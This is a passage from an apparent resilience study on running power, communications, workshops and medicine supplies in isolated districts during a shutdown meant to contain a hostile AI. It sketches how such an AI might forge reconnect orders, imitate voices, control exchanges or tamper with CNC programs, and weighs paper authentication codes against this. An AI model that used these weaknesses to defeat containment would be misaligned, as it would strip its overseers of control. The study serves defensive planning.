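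Fuel is a problem for many of the remaining power stations. Galloway warned that gas arrives almost "just in time", so an interruption in the supply can soon stop the generators. Gas pipelines may need electricity for their pumps, so a failure in either system can shut down the other. Diesel deliveries can also depend on electricity. One organisation in FERC's study pointed out that a fuel depot needs power to fill its lorries, and perhaps even to open the garage doors. Coal plants can stockpile fuel on site, and hydroelectric stations can draw on reservoirs, though a dry summer can empty them.

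Large transformers are harder to replace than fuel. Many are custom-built for their sites, and the National Academies warned that replacing them could take months or years. The Atlantic Council's *Is grid resilience possible in the hyperscale era?* puts the American backlog at three years or more in many cases. In one demonstration of emergency spares, engineers moved three compact transformers from St Louis to Houston and installed them in less than a week, but they had ordinary roads and a working economy. Making new transformers during a crisis would require specialised factories.

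The number of trained people limits the area more directly. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about four people, each working 42 hours a week. War on the Rocks, a defence website, puts the number of substations in the United States at 55,000, so staffing all of them would take about 220,000 people. FERC's participants said they wouldn't need somebody at every substation all the time, which would lower that total. But the total also assumes the bare minimum of one worker per shift, and some high-voltage jobs need two.

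### How large an area, and for how long?

The national figures work out to roughly one substation for every 6,000 Americans. A district of 300,000 people would have about 50, and would need 200 workers to staff them. At the same ration of 10 kWh a day, its homes would use about 50 MW on average, which a medium-sized hydroelectric station could supply. Water, hospitals and a few workshops would need more power, but a district that has prepared could provide 200 workers and one or two power stations.

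| Area | Plausible duration without networked control | What would probably give out first |
|---|---|---|
| A town or district of up to a few hundred thousand people, with its own hydroelectric or coal plant | Months | Fuel or water, then spare parts |
| A region made up of several islands, with trusted voice links | Weeks, perhaps longer with newly trained staff | Trained people |
| A continental grid at reduced power, with trusted voice links | Days | People and coordination |
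| A continental grid at normal power, with no communications | Hours | Overloaded lines |

These durations are judgements, because nobody has tried most of the cases. The first depends heavily on geography: a town beside a dam is much better placed than one that gets its electricity from solar farms and a gas pipeline. The experience of Ukraine's crews suggests that people can work breakers by hand for months, but those crews had a national grid to rely on.

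Keeping the islands separate would also limit the damage from an attack. FERC's participants said they might delay joining islands if a cyberattack had caused the blackout and nobody was sure the danger had passed. After a loss of control, that delay could last indefinitely. Each district would then have to keep its own reserve generators running in case its main one failed, whereas joined grids can share reserves.

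Small electrical islands might also be easier to reconcile with a shutdown meant to contain an AI. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, so a district with 50 MW, all of it already committed to homes, would have little to spare for one. Someone would still have to look for smaller computers and prevent a hospital's share from being diverted to a warehouse of servers.

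## How could people communicate if networks could not be trusted?

Districts that generate their own electricity would still need to contact each other, at least to agree on when to join their grids. Smith and colleagues reported that participants in RAND's exercises also wanted secure communications. "Secure" covers three separate needs: a channel that works when the internet and mobile networks don't, secrecy, and authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it.

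Authentication is probably the hardest part of communication to provide against an AI. The crew at a waterworks notices when a channel goes dead and falls back on its written plan, but if it believes a forged order to reconnect the pumps, it will reconnect them for the attacker. Enough forgeries would also make people doubt genuine orders.

People have usually recognized each other's messages by a familiar voice, a signature or a letterhead, all of which AI can now imitate. In 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call on which they had faked several of his colleagues. An isolated crew would have fewer ways to check a caller's identity than that employee had, and static on a shortwave radio would hide small mistakes in an imitated voice.

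### Radio, wires and couriers

Shortwave radio reaches the furthest without any equipment between sender and receiver, because a layer of the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to the ground. The figures below are rough and assume ordinary equipment.

| Channel | Range | Capacity | Power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortwave radio | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | One conversation or slow text | A car battery and a solar panel | Anyone can listen, jam it or locate the sender |
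| Local two-way radio | A few kilometres, more from a hill | One conversation per channel | A small rechargeable battery | Longer range needs relay stations, which need power |
| Dedicated copper line | Tens of kilometres without amplifiers | One conversation per pair of wires | Small batteries | Somebody can cut it or tap it |
| Dedicated fibre | About 80 kilometres between powered stations | Almost unlimited data | Mains or a large battery | The equipment at each end runs software |
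| Field telephones | About 20 to 35 kilometres | One conversation | Torch batteries and a hand crank | Crews must lay and guard the wire |
| Courier | As far as roads and fuel allow | Thousands of pages | Vehicle fuel | Slow, and somebody could rob, bribe or deceive the courier |

Shortwave might work better than usual in a blackout, since household electronics cause much of the interference. One listener told The SWLing Post, a shortwave radio blog, that the noise disappeared on every band when the power failed. But a solar storm strong enough to bring down a grid could also disrupt shortwave for hours or days.

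A simple telephone on a copper line works even if the house has no power, because the exchange sends electricity down the line from its own batteries. A telephone on a fibre line needs a battery in the house. Copper costs more to maintain, so companies are giving it up. BT set January 2027 as the date for closing Britain's old telephone network, and AT&T has said it wants to retire most of its American copper by the end of 2029.

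Computers have long run the telephone exchanges, so the public copper network would not be a safe channel. But a worker at the exchange could bypass the computers by joining the pair of wires from the waterworks directly to the pair from the hospital, and the two sites could then talk over field telephones. A town that wants this option has to ask the telephone company to leave those wires in the ground.

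### Emergency radio schemes

The United States already has an emergency shortwave scheme called SHARES. According to CISA's *SHARES Program Information*, it uses the existing radios of government agencies, infrastructure operators and disaster-response organisations to send critical messages when landlines and mobile phones fail. Stations relay each message until one of them can deliver it. The Minnesota Department of Health reports nearly 500 participants and about 200 channels. An archived page from the NCS, the federal communications body whose members developed SHARES, lists more than 1,000 stations in July 2004. Participants and stations are different units, so these figures don't show a decline.

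People can send messages through SHARES without anyone activating it first. CISA's *Accessing SHARES* says the flag word "SHARES" is enough to get a message through. Because that word is on a public website, using it doesn't prove who sent the message. The message must also support national security or emergency preparedness and go to a federal body, so a waterworks apparently couldn't use SHARES to order disinfectant from the next town. A government could relax that rule in a crisis.

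Capacity is a bigger problem. A 100-word message takes about five minutes to dictate slowly enough for somebody to write it down. With each of the 200 channels carrying one message at a time, SHARES could handle 2,400 messages an hour, so sending a separate order to each of the country's 55,000 substations would take 23 hours. One broadcast could reach them all if every substation had a receiver, but the substations would still have to take turns replying.

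Digital radio is faster than voice but reintroduces a dependence on software. CISA's *SHARES HF Working Group* lists a working group for Winlink, which sends email by radio and normally passes it to the internet at some point. Winlink also has a radio-only mode, and a reserve would need to practise using both that mode and plain voice.

Amateur radio operators could add many more stations. ARRL's *SHARES Interoperability Exercise to Use 5 MHz Channels, Involve Amateur Radio* (2016) announced an exercise in Pennsylvania in which SHARES stations would contact amateur stations on shared channels. But American rules forbid amateurs to hide the meaning of their messages, so a reserve that used amateur stations could not normally keep its messages secret.

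Rivers, a member of the ALLFED team, has proposed a shortwave network that needs no outside electricity and that a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse could not disable. Rivers suggests that it might cost relatively little, and a rough estimate supports this for the equipment. Dividing the United States into districts of 300,000 people would give about 1,100 districts. Two stations in each, at $3,000 per station for a radio, an aerial, a battery and a solar panel, would cost about $7 million. But paying four operators at each station $300 each for one day's practice a month would cost $32 million a year.

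The practice would be worth paying for. Radio World, a trade magazine for broadcasters, attributes failures of backup equipment to dead batteries, old fuel and wiring chewed by mice. It also warns that a broadcaster that feeds its transmitter over an internet link can lose the programme and remote control of the transmitter at the same time. A government that planned to address the public by ordinary radio would therefore need somebody at the transmitter with a microphone.

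### Ukraine's railway telephones

Ukraine's railway still has a closed Soviet-era telephone system that connects all of its roughly 1,450 stations. *The command center on rails* (McLean, El Sirgany and Streib, 2022) reports that this system became indispensable when Russia invaded in February 2022 and mobile service failed at some key stations. Managers used it for meetings twice a day to find out what was happening along the lines. The meeting that the reporters attended lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The executives then moved on because they believed Russian troops were hunting them.

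The telephones also carried military intelligence. Many railway staff live beside the track, and Essex's *How Ukraine's rail workers keep the trains running while under fire* describes them reporting how many Russian tanks had passed or how many paratroopers had landed. Managers passed the reports to the army.

The executives also had satellite internet, but they told McLean and colleagues that they switched it on only when desperate, because the signal could reveal where they were. A telephone wire emits far less signal for an enemy to detect. The company had also let local managers make decisions without asking their superiors, so it presumably needed fewer calls. A reserve could do the same by giving each crew written authority to act alone.

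This is good evidence that a closed telephone system can help coordinate a large service in a war. It is weaker evidence that one would work against an AI, because the Russians, as far as the reports show, were not imitating station managers on the line. Russian forces also captured parts of the railway, and a telephone in a captured station might still have been connected. In March 2025 a cyberattack took down the railway's computers, and restoring them took 89 hours, yet 96% of trains arrived on time, the Kyiv Independent (2025) reported. The newspaper did not attribute this to the telephones, though they may have helped.

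Wires are also easy to destroy. The Ukrainian fixed-line company Ukrtelecom said in mid-March 2022 that 80% of its district communication centres were working. The figure was 55% in the Kharkiv region and 4% in Luhansk, according to TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm.

### Checking who sent an order

The simplest check is to hang up and call back on a number from a printed list. This defeats a caller pretending to be the ministry, but not an AI that controls the telephone exchange and can answer the second call. Calling back by radio is even less effective, because anybody on the frequency can reply.

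People can still recognize each other face to face. An engineer who has met the courier before is hard to fool with an impostor, though an AI might have deceived the real courier. At a distance, two people who know each other can confirm their identities by asking about something that neither has written down or mentioned near a telephone. They will soon run out of such questions, and strangers can't use this method at all.

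People who do not know each other can use a code book to confirm who is calling. For example, a waterworks and a ministry hold the same printed table of random numbers. The waterworks names a row, the ministry answers with the four digits printed there, and both cross the row out. A forger without the table has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing right. But an AI that controlled the line could let the real ministry answer correctly and then replace the instruction that followed. A check that depended on the content of the instruction would guard against this better.

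### A one-time pad by hand

The one-time pad, the last layer in the example by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, needs only paper. Suppose the ministry wants the pumps to start at 06:30. It adds each digit of the time to the next unused digit of a random pad and drops any tens, so that 6 + 9 gives 5.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Pad | 7 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| What the ministry sends | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

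The waterworks has the same pad, subtracts it the same way and gets 0630. An eavesdropper hears 7544. If the pad had been 6709, the message would have been 1845, and every other time of day has an equally likely pad that fits. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper in this position learns nothing about which time the ministry chose. A superintelligence could guess that pumps usually start in the morning, but it could have guessed that without listening. It would still learn that somebody sent a message and how long it was.

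The pad doesn't prove who sent the message. An AI without a copy of the pad that guessed the order was 0630 could block the real transmission, add 1 to its first digit and 2 to its second, and send the result, 8744. The waterworks would subtract its pad and read 1830, and the town would have no water for 12 hours.

Random numbers can prevent this too, if the stations use them differently. Mathematicians worked out the method in the 1970s and early 1980s. The code book gives every order a number *m*, and the two stations share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, which they use only once. The sender adds a tag to the order:

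tag = remainder of (*a* × *m* + *b*) ÷ 101

If *a* is 12, *b* is 55 and the order is number 37, the sum is 12 × 37 + 55 = 499, and the tag is 95, the remainder after dividing by 101. The waterworks repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the tags differ. A forger who has seen the order and its tag still has 101 possible pairs of *a* and *b*. Each pair gives a different tag for any other order, so the forger has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right tag, however intelligent it is. Replacing 101 with a larger prime number, 999,983, cuts the chance to about one in a million, and a clerk can still do the multiplication on paper.

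A tag doesn't hide the message, so an amateur radio operator could probably send one without breaking the rule against secret messages. Tags also use much less paper than a pad. If two stations exchange 20 messages a day of 500 letters each for 90 days, a pad needs 900,000 random letters, which fill 900 pages at 1,000 letters a page. If each message is an order with its own number in the code book, tags for the same 1,800 messages need only 1,800 pairs of numbers, which fit on 36 pages at 50 lines a page.

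Someone has to deliver the pads before the crisis without letting anyone copy them on the way. Giving every pair among 1,100 districts its own pad would take more than 600,000 pads. Sending everything through a central station would take only 1,100, but whoever captured that station could read every message and forge any order. People also take shortcuts when they are impatient. In 1942 Soviet manufacturers printed some pad pages twice, which later allowed American and British codebreakers to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

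### Signatures and the attack on HAWK

Digital signatures avoid most of this work. The ministry keeps one secret key for signing orders and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A thousand waterworks could hold the same public key, and a spy in one of them still couldn't forge an order. Checking a signature needs a computer but no network. The waterworks would have to get the right public key from somebody they trusted, but it wouldn't matter who else saw it.

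The weakness of digital signatures is that nobody has proved they are hard to forge. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography researcher's blog, explains that public-key methods rest on a few mathematical problems that people believe are hard, but that too few people have studied for anyone to be certain. A proof would also settle P versus NP, a famous open question in mathematics.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how such a belief can fail. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had been submitted by its designers as a possible American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

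HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in the grid that attackers had not used before, which roughly halves the size of the problem they have to solve. Because the work grows exponentially with that size, the expected number of steps needed to attack the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the keys would restore the lost security, but it would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

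One of the designers, Leo Ducas, played down the AI's contribution. Several earlier attacks had come close, and a human reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). That is a fair point about credit, but it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on a signature. The attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, which Cryptography Engineering called particularly concerning.

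HAWK was an ambitious design that nobody had deployed, so its failure is weak evidence about the schemes already in use. More recently, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), American officials warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

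The newer standards look sound so far. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic separately found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack two of them, but the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. A panel of cryptographers that reviewed the result advised organisations to combine schemes built on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break everything.

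A reserve can't replace a weak signature scheme as easily as a company on the internet can, because somebody would have to carry new software to every site, and the news that the old scheme had failed might itself be forged. Signatures based on two kinds of mathematics would probably be enough for routine messages, such as requests for fuel. For the few orders that could destroy the reserve, above all an order to reconnect, it would be safer to also require a tag from a printed book. The book would need no updates, and its numbers would be as hard to guess in 30 years as on the day it was printed, provided nobody had copied them.

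## Could a disconnected workshop or factory make what it needs?

Radios, pumps and generators wear out, and a district that has lost its suppliers can repair them only with what it has. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, a study of how people might survive without crops, puts the running life of a standby generator at 10,000 to 30,000 hours. A generator running around the clock would therefore last 1.1 to 3.4 years, which is ample for a 90-day emergency. A reserve meant to last longer needs replacement parts, and eventually someone has to make them.

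### One pump bearing, traced back

A ball bearing lets a pump's shaft turn with little friction. It has two steel rings, a set of balls, a cage that keeps the balls apart, a seal and grease. A waterworks can buy one for perhaps $20 and fit it in an afternoon.

Making a ball bearing is much harder. The factory starts with steel with about 1% carbon, 1.5% chromium and almost no impurities, because a speck of slag can start a crack. Workers forge the rings, cut them to shape on a lathe, harden them in a furnace and grind them to within a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They then roll the balls between plates with abrasive until the balls match one another even more closely.

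The lathe needs cutting tools, and many of the best are made of tungsten carbide bound with cobalt. Only two American sites mine cobalt, according to Richards. Inspectors need gauges, and something more accurate to check the gauges against. They also have to let a warm part cool to the gauge's temperature before measuring it, because a steel ring 100 mm across grows by about 1.2 micrometres for every degree of warming. A worker who measures the ring while it is 10 degrees warmer than the gauge will grind it about 12 micrometres too small. Making grease, which is oil thickened with soap, takes a refinery and a chemical works. The furnace and all the machines need electricity.

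The steelworks, the grinding machine and the power station also use bearings, so a district couldn't build these industries one after another from nothing. It would need a stock of bearings before it could make any.

### How Russia and Germany coped without bearings

The best evidence comes from sanctions and war, since no one has tested how a bearing factory would fare against an AI. In spring 2022, the three foreign companies that supplied tapered roller bearings for Russia's freight wagons withdrew or stopped work. Evgeniy Semenov, head of the country's wagon builders' union, told Belov and Litvintsova (2022), in *WBU*, that Russia made none of the cages, rollers, seals or grease for these bearings. He said it also lacked the precision machines and test equipment, and had lost the skills it had in Soviet times.

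The country's largest wagon builder shut its plant for two and a half months, according to ROLLINGSTOCK Agency's *ChKPZ plans to master the production of tapered roller bearings*. Bearing News' *Bearing Industry Update on Ukraine* (2022) reported that most other industrial users of bearings kept operating with stocks already in the country, at higher prices.

The shortage then eased faster than Semenov's account suggests. By March 2023 a deputy minister was calling the problem practically solved, according to Interfax's *Industry and Trade Ministry reaches agreement on ball bearing deliveries* (2023). Russian factories had started production, and the government had approved imports from China and Uzbekistan. The deputy minister had an interest in saying so, but Railway Supply's *The import of cassette bearings for freight wagons in Russia* later reported that imports of this type had nearly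 stopped. Russia still bought most of the bearings for its lighter wagons from Kazakhstan.

Germany is a more encouraging case. The United States bombed its ball-bearing plants in 1943, expecting arms production to stop. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed part of the American study of the bombing, wrote in Outlook India that the attacks were "sadly useless". One reason, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), was that German industry had so much underused machinery that managers could easily replace what the bombs destroyed. Engineers also redesigned equipment to use fewer ball bearings.

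Both countries had tens of millions of people and working steel industries, and could trade with or plunder their neighbours. A small district could still copy the stock that kept most Russian factories running and the redesign that helped Germany.

### From repair to electronics

A workshop may be able to fit a bearing but not make one, or to make parts but not replace its own lathe.

| Task | What it requires | Could a district of 300,000 people do it? |
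|---|---|---|
| Repair | Hand tools, welding equipment, a lathe, manuals, stored bearings and seals | Yes |
| Making spare parts | Lathes and milling machines, a small foundry, metal bar, cutting tools, drawings | Shafts, gears and valves, yes; ball bearings, probably not |
| Making machine tools | Large castings, accurate screws and flat surfaces, motors, months of skilled work | Simple ones, slowly |
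| Making control electronics | Chips, circuit boards, clean chemicals, test equipment | Only from stored components |

The answers in the last column are judgements, and a clever substitute can move a job up the table. Instead of a ball bearing, for example, a town workshop can cast and bore a plain bearing, a sleeve of bronze or soft white metal with a film of oil between it and the shaft. Some ships and water turbines have used bearings of lignum vitae, a dense tropical wood, lubricated with water. A plain bearing usually wastes more power than a ball bearing, needs more attention and may not fit the pump without alterations.

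Making machine tools also depends less on existing machine tools than it seems to, because workers can make an accurate surface without a more accurate machine. They take three iron plates, coat one with dye, rub another against it and scrape away the high spots that pick up colour, then repeat this with every pair. Two plates can fit each other if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but three can all fit one another only if all three are flat. Engineers were using this method in the nineteenth century. In the 1980s the American machinist David Gingery published instructions for building a small metalworking shop, starting with a charcoal furnace and scrap aluminium. Hobbyists have built working lathes from these instructions, although they could buy motors and bolts.

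### The arithmetic of twenty inputs

If a factory needs *n* inputs, and each is available with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that it has all of them is *p*^*n*. With 20 inputs, the factory can work only 36% of the time if *p* is 0.95, and 82% of the time if *p* is 0.99.

Stored spares improve these odds considerably. If each input has a warehouse backup that is usable nine times out of ten, the input and its backup both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Each input is therefore available with probability 0.995, and all 20 are available about 90% of the time. Substitutes help by reducing the number of inputs needed. A design that needs only 10 inputs, each available with probability 0.95, works about 60% of the time without any warehouse.

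The formula can mislead when the inputs fail together. If only power cuts ever stop any of the 20 inputs, and they do so 5% of the time, the factory has everything it needs the other 95%. But a damp warehouse could ruin all the backups at once, much as NotPetya wiped nearly all of Maersk's domain controllers.

A small part such as a bearing is so cheap to stock that a town has little reason to make its own. If a waterworks uses two bearings a year on average, and they fail at random, five spares give it at least a 95% chance of lasting a year. For the same chance of lasting ten years, it needs 28, which would fit in a cupboard. The rubber seals and grease would age in storage, so the waterworks should rotate the stock, using the oldest bearings first.

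Steel is probably not the tightest limit either. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which is about settlements in space, gives a formula for how much of a material people must recycle. In its simplest form, when the amount in use stays constant, the recycled share must be at least 1 − *P* / (*N* × *q*), where *P* is new production, *N* is the population and *q* is what each person uses. A district that uses 50 kg of steel per person a year and makes 10 kg must recycle 80%. A town of 100,000 with 50,000 scrap cars, each containing 900 kg of steel, has about nine years' supply at that rate of use. However, steel from cars is better suited to brackets than to bearings because it tends to contain copper from the wiring.

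The same work warns that a settlement could make every product it uses and still import a critical input, such as bearing grease. It recommends stating how long a settlement could last without deliveries instead of calling it self-sustaining. This is good advice for a reserve too, because a planner can see from an estimate like "18 months, limited by seals" what to buy next.

### Hand-operated and computer-controlled tools

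On a hand-operated lathe, a machinist turns wheels to move the cutter and measures the part as it takes shape. A computer-controlled (CNC) machine moves the cutter by following a program. The figures below are rough, and the times are invented examples for making a simple pump shaft.

| | Hand-operated | Computer-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one shaft | 1.5 hours | 4.1 hours, mostly programming and setting up |
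| Time for 100 shafts | 51 hours | 14 hours |
| Typical precision | 0.01 to 0.02 mm, with a skilled operator | 0.005 to 0.01 mm, for part after part |
| Skill | Years of practice at the machine | Programming and setting up, and specialists for repairs |
| Dependence on the maker | Low, since another workshop can make most parts | High, for software, circuit boards and sometimes unlock codes |

With these times, the CNC machine is quicker for batches of eight or more, and a saved program would make the next batch quicker still. GAO's *Followup on Use of Numerically Controlled Equipment To Improve Defense Plant Productivity* (1979), a US government audit, similarly found that automatically controlled tools offered savings, particularly in small batches, but that conventional tools were more appropriate for many jobs. It also warned that, without close management, the automatic tools might not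 work as intended in a mobilisation. A workshop that mostly makes single replacements would lose little by using hand-operated lathes, provided it still had people who could run them.

A workshop can depend on a machine tool's manufacturer for permission to use it after moving it. Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* reports that Mazak, a Japanese company, began fitting its machines with a device that disables them after they are moved, until the company supplies a code. The purpose was to keep advanced tools out of countries such as North Korea. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* reports that another maker, Marubeni Citizen, made a similar device standard in April 2007. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) describes an owner who had bought a Mori Seiki machine outright and found that moving it at all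 would lock it, and that getting permission could take a month.

A government that hurriedly moved such machines into a protected building could find itself unable to use them. These reports are old and one comes from a machinists' forum, so a buyer should ask about the current model. The safest course is to move the machine, obtain the code and then run the machine with the network unplugged, all before a crisis.

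CNC machines are also easy to sabotage. In *Uncovering Security Blind Spots in CNC Machines*, Trend Micro reports that it tested controllers from four manufacturers and found three at risk of ransomware, which locks a machine until its owner pays. An intruder could also change the recorded dimensions of a cutting tool so that the machine cuts to the wrong depth. *The Security Risks Faced by CNC Machines in Industry 4.0*, the company's full study, describes attacks that introduce defects too small for inspectors to notice. Disconnecting the machine makes this harder, but somebody still has to bring it a program for every new part. An AI that tampered with those programs could leave a reserve with bearings that fail after a few months.

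### What small-scale projects have built

Open Source Ecology, an American project founded by Marcin Jakubowski, has an ambitious plan for local manufacturing. Its Global Village Construction Set is a list of 50 machines, from a tractor to a circuit maker, that a small community could build from free designs.

By April 2018, after ten years' work, the project had prototypes of 18 of the 50 machines, including 3D printers, small tractors and a press that makes bricks from earth, according to Open Source Ecology's *OSE Current Status*. Its *GVCS State of Completion* lists finished building guides for only five machines, which are a tractor, the brick press, a soil pulveriser, a portable engine unit and a 3D printer. The project knows of dozens of copies of its machines around the world and plans to complete the set by the end of 2028. In *Machines* (2023), an online forum discussion, a long-time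 follower complained that the project "does not progress very much" and that its community had not grown.

People have built useful machines this way, and a tractor that its owner can repair is worth having in a reserve. But the builders start with factory-made steel, engines, motors and electronics, which they buy from the economy that a reserve would have to do without. The project is good evidence that machines can be assembled and repaired locally, but weak evidence that a village could make a bearing, let alone the chip in a 3D printer.

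### Chips and simple controllers

No country could put a leading-edge chip factory in reserve. Such a factory costs more than $20 billion and prints features with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that do this, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. The factory would stop without continuing supplies of ultrapure chemicals, gases and replacement parts, and visiting engineers to maintain its equipment.

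Older chip factories could make the chips a waterworks needs. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors and features about 10 micrometres across. In 2021 an American hobbyist, Sam Zeloof, used second-hand equipment in his family's garage to make a chip with 100 transistors and features of a similar size. A pump controller needs more transistors than that, but a factory from the 1990s can easily make one, along with the chips for a simple radio. The factory would still need pure silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals from elsewhere.

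A stock of finished controllers looks like a much better buy. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 200 controllers, and each fails on average once in 25 years. The town should expect 80 failures in ten years, and 95 spares would give it about a 95% chance of having enough. Three such stocks in each of 1,100 American districts would take about 310,000 controllers and cost $310 million at $1,000 each.

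The main chips for all of them would fit on about 130 wafers, since a 200 mm wafer holds some 3,000 chips of 10 square millimetres, of which perhaps 2,400 would work. Even a small chip factory processes thousands of wafers a month, so it would finish the nation's order in days and then be mostly idle for ten years.

Controllers age in storage as some of their capacitors dry out and their memory chips slowly lose data, so technicians would have to test them and reload their programs from a trusted copy. A standard controller can run a pump or a valve, but a hospital scanner or a solar inverter needs its own circuit boards. The town must store spares of those boards or plan to manage without the machines.

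### Large transformers

Large transformers are too expensive to stockpile as freely as controllers and too specialised for a town workshop to make. The core is a stack of thin sheets of special steel, and the windings are copper wrapped in paper. Factories dry the assembly under vacuum before filling it with oil, because damp insulation can fail. Small repair shops can rewind the transformer that serves a street, but one for a power station can weigh hundreds of tonnes.

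Before the pandemic, buyers typically waited 7 to 14 months for a large transformer, according to Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* shows the average wait rising from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. POWER reported that it was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for transformers that raise a power station's output to transmission voltage. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) noted signs of improvement that September, but in May 2026 ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* still reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

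Much of that time is spent waiting behind other orders. American demand for power-station transformers grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, partly because of new solar farms and data centres. In an emergency, a government could put a hospital's supply ahead of a data centre's, so the older figure of 7 to 14 months is a better guide to how long the work takes, provided the transformer factory has power, steel and staff.

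The United States has no large government stockpile of transformers. Congress asked the Department of Energy in 2015 to plan a strategic transformer reserve, and in 2017 the department recommended relying on spares that utilities share. Under one such scheme, which the Edison Electric Institute set up in 2006, members must sell their spares to an affected utility after a terrorist attack that leads the president to declare an emergency. That condition might not cover an attack by an AI, and it almost certainly wouldn't cover a shutdown ordered by the government.

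Standard designs would let a shared stock of spares cover much more equipment. Suppose a region has 20 identical large transformers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a replacement takes three years. Two spares would be enough about 98% of the time. If all 20 were different, two spares could protect only two of them. This estimate counts only ordinary failures, and an attack could destroy several transformers at once.

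A town beside its own hydroelectric station might not need the largest transformers, because many generators produce electricity at around 13,800 volts, which a local network can use directly. This only works over short distances, because carrying the same power at a tenth of the voltage takes ten times the current and loses 100 times as much energy in the same wire.

### How many people would it take?

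Estimates of the smallest self-sustaining society range from about 100 people to a billion, largely because they are for different kinds of society. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) gives the lowest estimate, calculating that 110 people could survive on Mars without help from Earth.

Salotti compared the hours of work that survival takes with the hours that people have. If a lone settler would need *r* hours a year for some activity, each member of a group of *n* needs *r* / *n*^α. The exponent α is higher for work that people can easily share. For making solar cells, Salotti puts *r* at 1,880 hours and α at 0.6, so in a group of 110 each person's share falls to 112 hours a year. (A Martian year is 687 days.)

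These inputs are guesses, as Salotti largely acknowledges, and some are hard to believe. They imply that the equivalent of fewer than two people could make all the solar cells, and about 27 could do all the mining, metalworking, glassmaking, chemistry and tailoring. Salotti also assumes the settlers can do this without computers or robots.

The result is also sensitive to how much of their time settlers can work. The paper puts this at 31.25%, but its assumptions about sleep, meals and children give 43.75%, and only the higher figure reproduces the answer of 110. At 31.25%, the same list of activities would need about 330 people. *Mars Colonization* takes a minimum of 5,000 from the astronomer Chris Impey, but that figure appears in a discussion of whether settlers would have enough children, so it is little evidence about whether they could manufacture parts such as bearings.

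At the other extreme, the novelist Charles Stross estimated that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and one billion people, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). His reasoning, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that even a specialty that needs only 500 people has to train 20 newcomers a year, and somebody has to teach them. A district with 150,000 workers could fill only 300 specialties of that size, even if none of them grew food.

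In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), used history to estimate how many people a modern economy needs. The rich industrial countries of the late twentieth century made nearly everything such an economy needed, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He derived a lower figure, about 600 million, from American trade data. Both figures are upper bounds, since a smaller population might also be enough.

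Stross and Quiggin's standard is too high for a reserve, which doesn't need to make jet engines or the latest phones. Sweden before the First World War is a closer comparison. It had about 5.5 million people in 1910, when SKF was already making ball bearings there and another Swedish company, ASEA, was making generators and transformers. But Sweden imported most of its coal and sold its products abroad. This suggests that a few million people could make most of the simple equipment in a reserve, if they had fuel and could trade among themselves. A single district of 300,000 would have to rely on stored supplies while it and its neighbours decided which of them would make parts such as bearings.

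## How could medicines be stored and made in isolation?

A wrapped ball bearing can last for decades in storage, but most medicines have an expiry date one to five years after manufacture. A district that wants a medical reserve has to keep replacing or testing its medicines, or be able to make more. The evidence on how well these approaches work comes from military stores, the COVID-19 pandemic and ransomware attacks on hospitals, none of which involved a hostile AI.

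### Finished medicines, ingredients and factories

Finished medicines are the quickest to use, since a nurse can hand out tablets the day the warehouse opens. A reserve can also hold active pharmaceutical ingredients (APIs), the compounds that act on the body, usually as powder in sealed drums. According to RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory specialists, President Trump's August 2025 order on the American API reserve described APIs as "cheaper" and as having "a longer storage period than finished drugs".

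Workers still have to mix the powdered active ingredient with fillers and press it into tablets, or dissolve it in sterile water and seal it in vials. Phlow's *Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Reserve (SAPIR®)* therefore lists domestic factories as a core part of a reserve of active ingredients. Although Phlow sells this kind of service, its point is sound.

| | How long it keeps | What it needs before a patient can use it |
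|---|---|---|
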